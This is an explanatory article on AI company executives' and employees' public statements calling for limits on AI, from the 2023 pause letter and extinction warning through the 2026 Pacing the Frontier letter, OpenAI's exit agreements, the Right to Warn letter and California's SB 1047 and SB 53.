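# AI company employees and executives who call for binding international limits on AI

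## What a call for binding international limits is, and who signs from inside the companies

A call for binding international limits on AI is a public request for several states to restrict the development or use of AI under a legally binding agreement that they enforce. Many academics, campaigners and former politicians have signed such calls. Since 2023, executives and employees of the companies building the most capable AI systems have also signed public statements about the dangers of their own work, and some have asked governments to restrict or forbid parts of it.

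Few of these insiders have signed a call to ban any kind of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The institute's November tally, *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), lists six signers from the current staff of Anthropic, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind, none of them in leadership. Nobody at Meta or xAI had signed. The only chief executive listed was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai.

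Nine months after that call, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI, in case they are needed. On launch day the signers included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026). Together, those three companies had about seventy times as many signers as the fifteen on the earlier call.

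The difference in wording probably does not explain all of this gap. Anyone could sign the call for a prohibition, whereas the 2026 letter was for employees of AI companies. The fifteen were also counted only weeks after the call launched, and AI had become much more capable by the following July. Still, the first count included no leaders of the three companies and the second included many, which is hard to explain by recruitment alone.

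### The terms

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report on company safety practices, also grades the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

An example of superintelligence would be a single system that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers and programmers at their own work. Definitions vary, which would matter to anyone drafting a ban. The Future of Life Institute uses the term for AI that would outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nolan's (2025) *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* describes a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity, which seems a higher standard. Some insiders think superintelligence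 by either definition is close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

In automated AI research, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For example, a model might propose a change to how its successor learns, write the code, run the experiment and keep the change if the results improve, without a human researcher doing any of these steps. When each generation of models builds the next, this is usually called recursive self-improvement. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* want the means to slow this part of AI development.

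The proposed limits include red lines and prohibitions. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the rules forbid whatever its benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives the example of a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system. A company could respect that line and still build AI of any capability. A prohibition bars everyone from developing a class of systems until stated conditions are met. For superintelligence, the proposed conditions are broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The two categories overlap, since some of the campaign's example red lines also restrict development, such as a ban on developing systems that nobody could immediately switch off after losing control of them.

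A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing models above some level. Anthropic announced a small one on 30 November 2026. The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

Pacing is deliberate control over how fast the most capable AI advances, and it can mean slowing without stopping. On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a pacing rule that would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train later ones. His rule would need an act of Congress, but pacing can also be voluntary. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three US state laws on AI safety called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

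The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is a fair example of a limit that is both binding and international. States that join it must destroy their chemical weapons, and a permanent body checks that they do. That body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the convention as a precedent. They also point out that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is already a binding treaty on AI. That treaty protects human rights and does not regulate the technology itself, so it does not limit what a frontier company may build.

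### Four questions to put to a statement

Four questions bring out most of what separates one statement from another:

1. What do the signers want to limit?
2. Would the limit bind in law?
3. Would it be international?
4. Would it apply now, or only if some condition comes about?

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the shortest of the texts, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is a warning rather than a call for binding limits, since a government could adopt every word of it without restricting anything. The table compares it with a request for tools, a demand for a ban, and two proposals of other kinds.

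| Statement | What to limit | Binding in law? | International? | Now or on a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 warning | Nothing specific | No | A "global priority", with no agreement proposed | No limit to apply |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Uses and behaviours that states have yet to choose | Yes, with enforcement | Yes | Agreement by the end of 2026 |
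| Future of Life Institute, 2025 call for a ban | Development of superintelligence | Implied, with no enforcer named | Left open | Now, until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Nothing yet; the request is for tools to pace automated AI development | No | Yes, with US support | Only if the need arises |
| Amodei's proposed halting power, November 2026 | Models too powerful to contain easily | Yes | No, United States only | When the government uses the power |

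Only the red lines call is for limits that are both international and legally binding, and even that description needs qualifying. Its signers urged governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement. The treaty, the national regulators and the inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency come from the organisers' FAQ, which notes that it may not capture every signatory's views. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats, so signers have accepted that some binding limits should exist without saying which.

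The call to prohibit superintelligence clearly specifies what nobody should build, but it mentions no treaty, legislature or inspector. Someone could sign it hoping for either a world agreement or an American statute. It doesn't explicitly demand a binding international limit, though people often describe it that way. Their interpretation is reasonable, since a ban in one country would leave everyone else free to build superintelligence.

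On the fourth question, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* criticizes the companies directly. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The index objected that every such offer depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. It also objected that nobody had said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. Without a defined trigger, anyone can keep saying that the conditions for a pause have not been met. The institute campaigns for a ban and is not neutral, but its complaint is easy to check against the texts and seems right.

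A conditional request still has some value. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said when he signed the July letter that he did not know whether or when slowing AI might be necessary, only that there had to be a plan for how to do it. His comment appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz thinks the letter drew so many names because people could sign it while doubting that the moment to act had come.

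### The kinds of signer

Chief executives can change what their companies do, so their names draw the most attention and the most suspicion. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed the 2023 warning. It was vaguer than an earlier letter asking for a pause in training, which Altman had not signed. He complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

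Cofounders have standing but do not always control their companies. Jared Kaplan is both a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, whereas Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, signed the July 2026 letter as head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. Senior scientists are probably the people to listen to on technical matters, such as how close AI is to doing AI research, because they see models before release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed both the July letter and the red lines call, as did Zaremba. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind also signed the red lines call. Its organisers invite only people "of significant standing or achievement", so the shortage of ordinary employees among the signatories is weak evidence of what such employees think.

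Most insider signatures come from people in less senior jobs. The launch-day list that akrolsmir saved includes hundreds of engineers and researchers, as well as a recruiter, an account executive who sells to the public sector, a content producer at Meta and a consultant to Anthropic. Some signers worked at Amazon or Microsoft. A signer described as an employee of a frontier AI company therefore does not necessarily build frontier models.

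The signers are also a small minority of their colleagues. Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures by its LinkedIn staff count and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind, in figures that thezvi reproduces. These percentages are rough, and DeepMind's may be too high because the list gives most of the Google signers simply as "Google" and at least one of them works in its cloud business. No one can tell from a missing name whether the person disagreed, felt nervous or never saw the letter.

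Outsiders can count anonymous signers but can't judge their rank or expertise. On launch day in July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, a little under a quarter. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half the signers were anonymous on a February 2026 letter in which Google and OpenAI staff urged their employers to refuse military demands concerning domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. A larger share may have hidden their names because that letter directly named companies and a government department, but the article gives no reasons.

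Former employees no longer answer to the company, but they may still be bound by its contracts. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Former employees' knowledge also becomes outdated, and this happens quickly in AI.

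People move between these groups, so any count of insiders depends on when it is made. Jacob Coxon signed in July 2026 as an Anthropic employee, then resigned in September with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). John Schulman signed the 2023 warning as a cofounder of OpenAI and the 2026 letter as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI developer. Anca Dragan was a Berkeley professor in 2023 and a Google vice-president in 2026.

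### A signature is not an endorsement

The employer's name beside a signature identifies the signer without committing the employer. An engineer has no authority to promise that the company will support a treaty, and the company can continue its lobbying and training plans unchanged. *Pacing the Frontier* states that signers' comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

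A company's endorsement is separate from its employees' signatures, and Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter only after it was public. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition". OpenAI, in the passage that thezvi quotes, said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on tools for pacing, which was supportive but did not back the letter by name. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an earlier campaign, lists Z.ai itself as a signatory organisation.

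In its own index, the Future of Life Institute confuses employees' support with their company's. It grades companies partly on whether they endorse its superintelligence statement, and its evidence for this is the number of staff who signed. But the six signatures at Anthropic show only what those six employees support. A chief executive's signature is harder to interpret, because the signer could make the position company policy. Even so, when Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the call for a ban, he did not commit the company to stop.

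Organisers check that signers are who they claim to be. The Future of Life Institute puts every published signature on its open letters through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It labels signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared their support. The red lines organisers review each submission and send a confirmation email before they publish a name. For the February 2026 letter, outsiders ran the list and confirmed that every signer currently worked at Google or OpenAI, including the anonymous signers, whose identities readers cannot check for themselves.

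## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 called on AI companies to stop part of their work for at least six months. The extinction statement, published about ten weeks later in May, proposed no specific measures. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the statement but not the letter.

### The request for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium". The labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter also called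 for longer-term measures, including new regulators, legal liability for harm, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

The letter called for an immediate limit on one activity. It proposed a government ban only as a fallback, so the limit would become legally binding only if the companies did not pause voluntarily. The letter addressed "all AI labs" and mentioned governments in the plural, but it did not ask states to agree on the limit together. It proposed no treaty and no way for one state to check on another. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the companies affected as a very small group and argues that six months would be too short for other countries to catch up.

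It also left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. In the FAQs, the institute suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold, but it didn't say what the threshold should be. Its main precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and government experts agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after researchers had halted some of that work. The comparison is imperfect because the biologists stopped their own experiments, while most signers of the pause letter were asking someone else to stop.

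The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. They quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows, and replied, "That point is now." I think this exchange shows that the institute and OpenAI disagreed mainly about timing.

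### Which insiders signed in March

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but the total is weak evidence of support within AI companies. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names. Anthony Aguirre of the institute said that his staff had verified the top signatories and that checking the whole list "exceeds our capacity", according to Carrier Management (2023).

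The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, and three researchers at DeepMind: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Krakovna also cofounded the institute, so her signature is not independent support. Elon Musk signed as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and launched xAI later that year.

Less senior employees signed too. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early names, includes four people from Google outside DeepMind, three from Meta, two from Amazon and six from Microsoft among its first 837 entries. Several people appear twice, and one Microsoft tester is listed as both a current and a former employee. None of these entries gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Someone from either company may have signed later, but a well-known employee would probably have appeared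 in the institute's selection, which includes nobody from either company.

Mostaque was the exception among chief executives in signing the letter. A spokesperson for the institute told Reuters that Altman had not signed (Narayan, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*). Hassabis and Amodei are also missing from the selection of signatories. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). Mostaque probably had less to lose than they did, since Stability AI was best known for generating images and was not a leading contender to surpass GPT-4.

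The institute believed that the companies would welcome a pause and that they kept training only because they feared their competitors. If so, a joint commitment would have let them pause without falling behind. The institute gave no evidence for this, and no leading company accepted the proposal. Other critics disputed the need for a pause at all. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University, told Reuters that such statements were "meant to raise hype" and that researchers should face stricter transparency requirements instead.

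The six months passed without a general pause or a government moratorium, and developers went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4.

### A sentence that executives could sign

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warning did not specify anything to limit, so the other three questions do not apply.

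Many of the people just below the three chief executives also signed the extinction statement, including OpenAI cofounders Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, its technology chief Mira Murati, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed as well. By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories had about 30 people from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and more than 60 from Google DeepMind, most of them researchers and engineers.

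Meta was the main company missing from the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and Time found no Meta employees on the list of signatories at launch. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had dismissed the idea that AI threatened human existence. Two Meta employees later appeared on the list, one of them a director of marketing science.

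The pause letter's early list has three DeepMind names and the extinction statement has more than sixty, but the counts are not strictly comparable. The early list covers only the letter's first days, while the statement had well over a year to collect names. The chief executives' choices are better evidence that what each text demanded affected who signed it. They signed the statement, which required nothing of them, and not the pause letter, although both appeared in the same season and AI had barely changed in between.

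The extinction statement's lack of a specific demand was probably only one reason chief executives were readier to sign it than the pause letter. Signing the letter also meant endorsing its description of AI labs in an "out-of-control race" and its objection to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which few chief executives would do. Some may also have been put off because Musk had signed the letter and his foundation was the institute's biggest contributor. The one-sentence statement accused nobody and came from an organisation with a much lower profile.

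Mostaque, Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, as did Nancy Chang of Google and Jennifer Waldern of Microsoft, so at least these six did not use the statement to avoid asking for a pause.

### What the executives proposed themselves

Executives did make specific proposals of their own that spring. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. He called regulation "urgent", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). The licensing would have been binding, but an American agency could not have licensed developers in other countries.

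Six days later came OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman, Sutskever and their cofounder Greg Brockman. It went further in two ways:

- **A limit on speed.** Governments could set up a joint project that existing developers would join. Alternatively, developers could agree to cap how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement.
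- **An international inspector.** The world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power.

"Governance of superintelligence" suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make inspection practical. It also suggested that companies first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might require, and that individual countries then put the rules into law.

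By the four questions, the post was much closer to a binding international limit than anything the three chief executives signed that spring. It identified what to restrict and would have given an international body the power to restrict it. Its weakness was timing, since it said only "eventually" and set no threshold or date. It also said that existing systems carried risks in line with those of other internet technologies, and that models below the threshold should be exempt from licences and audits, so on that description the new authority would have had nothing to restrict in May 2023.

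The pause letter and OpenAI's founders both called for outside audits, tracking of computing power and new bodies to oversee the most capable systems. The founders were even willing to consider limiting the pace of progress. But they disagreed with the letter about stopping, and wrote that preventing superintelligence altogether would need something like "a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. That argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a six-month pause by the few companies able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4.

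Congress did not create the licensing agency, and governments have not set up the international inspector. Licensing did have supporters outside the industry, including the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice, which together published the letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future* in October 2023.

Time reported that Altman had called for global rules while pushing back against the European Union's proposals. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction warning was a marketing ploy, an early form of the charge that executives issued warnings to shape the rules.

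### Speaking up without leaving

The Center for AI Safety explained in a preface why the statement was so short. It said that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared the concern, so that each would know the others had it too. A researcher who privately feared extinction might have kept quiet for years if she assumed that her colleagues would think her a crank. If she saw her chief executive's name near the top of a public list, she would know that others shared her fear.

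That same month, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, had left Google and then warned about the dangers of AI. After 30 May, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could give much the same warning while keeping their jobs, and would be agreeing with their employers' leaders.

This was probably the statement's main effect on insiders, though it's easy to exaggerate. Kenton, Krakovna and Kumar had already signed a more demanding text in March, and all three signed the May statement as Google DeepMind staff. Krakovna, Waldern and Robert O'Callahan of Google, who had also signed the pause letter, later signed the 2025 red lines call while still working for the same companies or their parent groups, according to the campaign's list, *Individual Signatories*. These cases show that signing did not have to end a career, but they are not evidence about employees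 who stayed silent.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that the problem needed "global action" and as much effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. The statement's signatories could still disagree about whether to license developers, limit the pace of progress or carry on as before.

The statement was about global priorities, and it did not help employees who were concerned about their own company. An OpenAI researcher who said that AI might cause human extinction was now repeating Altman's view. But the statement did not protect her if she wanted to say that OpenAI was taking too many risks, or to publish what she knew about its safety practices.

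## The 2024 letters on the right to speak and on California's safety bill

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticized it risked losing shares they had already earned. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let them speak publicly about risks. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed another letter, backing a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Neither letter called for international limits, but they are relevant here because the first concerned what insiders risk by signing public statements, and in the second, employees publicly disagreed with their own employers about a binding law.

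### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Equity "vests" when the employee has worked long enough to own it. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a tech worker's pay and can be worth millions if the company succeeds.

OpenAI gave departing employees a general release to sign, which included a promise not to criticize the company, known as a non-disparagement provision. The paperwork could give the impression that they had to sign to keep their vested equity. OpenAI acknowledged this in a later memo to former staff, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

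The promise lasted for life. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, wrote that former employees could not even admit the agreement existed, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, signers also had to avoid any action that might damage the company's finances or reputation, and they were personally liable, without limit, for any harm they caused.

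Piper's second report described how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One man refused to sign and got legal advice anyway. OpenAI then dropped its claim that it could cancel his equity and said it could prevent him from selling it. This threat was nearly as serious because OpenAI was private, so he could not sell his stake on a stock exchange. Most of the former employees signed.

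Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes that many tech companies use non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's staff objected to having to stay silent to keep shares they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Read literally, the ban on harming OpenAI's finances could have covered signing a call for limits, since complying with the 2023 pause letter, for example, would probably have cost OpenAI money. A former employee who had signed the exit papers had good reason to fear that adding her name would breach them. So the absence of former OpenAI staff from a critical statement published before May 2024 is very weak evidence of what they believed.

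### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024

Piper's first report appeared in mid-May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced they were leaving OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team.

Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote.

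Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. One, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company, and Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents giving OpenAI this power over former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a more serious allegation. Fortune (2025) reported that he said in a court declaration of April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

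On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to:

- stop enforcing the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms they had agreed to
- remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers
- release former employees from existing non-disparagement obligations, unless the obligation was mutual

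In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the person leaving. Senior people are probably the most likely to negotiate one, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former insiders silent. Bloomberg said the release covered "a majority" of past employees, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* questioned whether everyone had received it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress the agreements had caused.

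The announced changes gave former employees more freedom to criticize OpenAI but didn't end its confidentiality agreements. A former employee could now call the company reckless but might still be unable to publish the test results that had convinced her.

### The right to warn

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo. Their main complaint was about confidentiality.

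| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

The letter argues that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They have only weak duties to share it with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company, which may be ignoring the problem.

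The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they focus on illegal conduct. For example, if a researcher finds that a model gives useful advice on making a dangerous virus and her company decides to release it anyway, she has no crime to report unless a law forbids the release.

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish critics through their vested benefits.
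2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. It would give employees some freedom to publish confidential material, and the letter does not specify who decides whether another process has failed. A company could reasonably worry that someone who had lost an internal argument would call the process inadequate and go to the press. The signers partly addressed this worry by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Companies could therefore narrow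 the fourth principle a good deal by setting up that process, as the second principle requires.

All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names. The letter doesn't give each person's reason, but it says that some signers "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Their fear is understandable, because they depended on OpenAI for their salaries and the company had admitted less than two weeks earlier that its exit papers had contained the equity threat. The first principle's mention of vested benefits suggests that the signers were worried about money as well as their jobs.

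Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee who gave his name. The letter names no company, but the former employees who promoted it mostly criticized OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, told the New York Times in an interview Platformer quoted that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI that could do anything a human can. Nanda may therefore have had less reason to fear his employer's reaction. Ramana Kumar, who had signed the 2023 pause letter as a DeepMind researcher, signed this one after leaving.

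When a reporter asked OpenAI that August about Kokotajlo's comments and the company's treatment of whistleblowers, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois answered that company policy protected employees' rights to raise issues, according to The Markup (2024). This did not answer the letter's main complaint, because the signers had said that they could raise concerns inside the company and wanted to be able to take them outside.

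None of the four principles would limit what a company may build. The letter's signatories asked employers for voluntary commitments and did not ask any state to act.

### The September letter on SB 1047

A few weeks later, part of the letter's demand appeared in SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. For AI models that cost at least $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and to take steps to reduce those risks.

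In June 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recommended changes to the bill, and its analysis quoted the letter's phrase "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The Markup reports that lawmakers expanded the bill's whistleblower protections on the committee's recommendation. The letter was probably one of several influences, since Vox had also published its reports on the exit agreements shortly before.

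The expanded terms addressed risks that are legal. Existing California law mainly protected workers who reported illegal conduct. SB 1047 would have let an employee tell the state's attorney general or labor commissioner about any model capable of causing critical harm, and it would have prevented employers from blocking the disclosure.

On 9 September, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, which was then on his desk. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Axios counted about 120 signers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113, which may be an earlier count.

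According to the San Francisco Standard's count, which Tech.co reproduces, 37 of the signers worked at companies that opposed the bill:

- **Google DeepMind:** 19
- **OpenAI:** 15
- **Meta:** 3

These 37 people are the best evidence of open disagreement, because they asked the state to impose legal duties that their own employers were trying to stop. Many other signers had already left the companies they disagreed with, including Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher who had signed the June letter. Others worked for companies that were more favorable to the bill, including Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill.

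Tech.co lists anonymous signers separately from the 37, which suggests that the 15 OpenAI employees gave their names. If so, that is a change from June, when all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. OpenAI had renounced the equity threat by then, but the two letters also carried different risks. The June letter was a complaint about how AI companies treated their own staff, while the September letter supported a bill and signers didn't have to accuse anyone. Signing alongside a hundred colleagues may also be less frightening than signing alongside twelve. The 37 were still a small minority of the staff at these companies.

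### How the companies divided

OpenAI said SB 1047 would slow innovation and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The case for national rules is reasonable, because a developer facing fifty different state laws could put a lot of effort into compliance without making its models safer. Saunders and Kokotajlo didn't believe this was OpenAI's only reason for opposing the bill. "We cannot wait for Congress to act," they wrote in a letter quoted by Business Insider, adding that any later federal law could override California's.

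This is a good reply to the argument for waiting. A state law would give California some protection if Congress passed nothing, and Congress could still replace it later. The reply doesn't answer the objection that the bill was badly designed.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also contrasted OpenAI's opposition to the bill with Altman's testimony to Congress in favour of regulation. This was an early version of the charge that AI companies ask for regulation in general but fight specific proposals.

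Anthropic had concerns about an earlier version of the bill and asked for amendments. In August, after lawmakers had made some of them, Dario Amodei wrote that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous" but that others could meaningfully help prevent serious risks. The bill's sponsors summarized the company's final view as "good on balance" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The blog Astral Codex Ten, which favoured the bill, counted Anthropic and xAI as supporters and OpenAI, Meta and Google as opponents. OpenAI employees who signed the September letter were therefore contradicting their employer, while those at Anthropic were more or less repeating the company's position.

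Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he promised to work with the legislature, federal partners and technology experts on a better approach. He wanted to protect people against "actual threats" without needlessly holding back the technology. Wiener replied that the message contradicted itself, since it faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said that voluntary commitments from industry were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

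The employees' support had not been enough. Thousands of members of the public had also asked Newsom to sign the bill, but the US Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did prominent politicians in his own party, including Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco.

SB 1047's rules would have been binding and would not have depended on a future emergency. But it was a state bill and proposed no agreement with any other government. It also set conditions on building powerful models without capping how powerful they could become.

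### What the law protects now

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. In the meantime, he had convened a working group on frontier AI, whose report helped shape the new bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 wrote into law the safety commitments that companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

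OpenAI was still wary of separate state rules. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) recommended that the state avoid requirements that duplicate or are inconsistent with those of "similar democratic regimes", and said it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI.

The whistleblower provisions survived in the new law. The Governor of California (2025) announced that it protects people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a frontier developer may not make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to:

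- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over the employee
- a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem

The developer may not retaliate against the employee for such a report either. These terms would have helped some of the people who wrote the June 2024 letter, because a confidentiality agreement can no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting such a risk to the attorney general.

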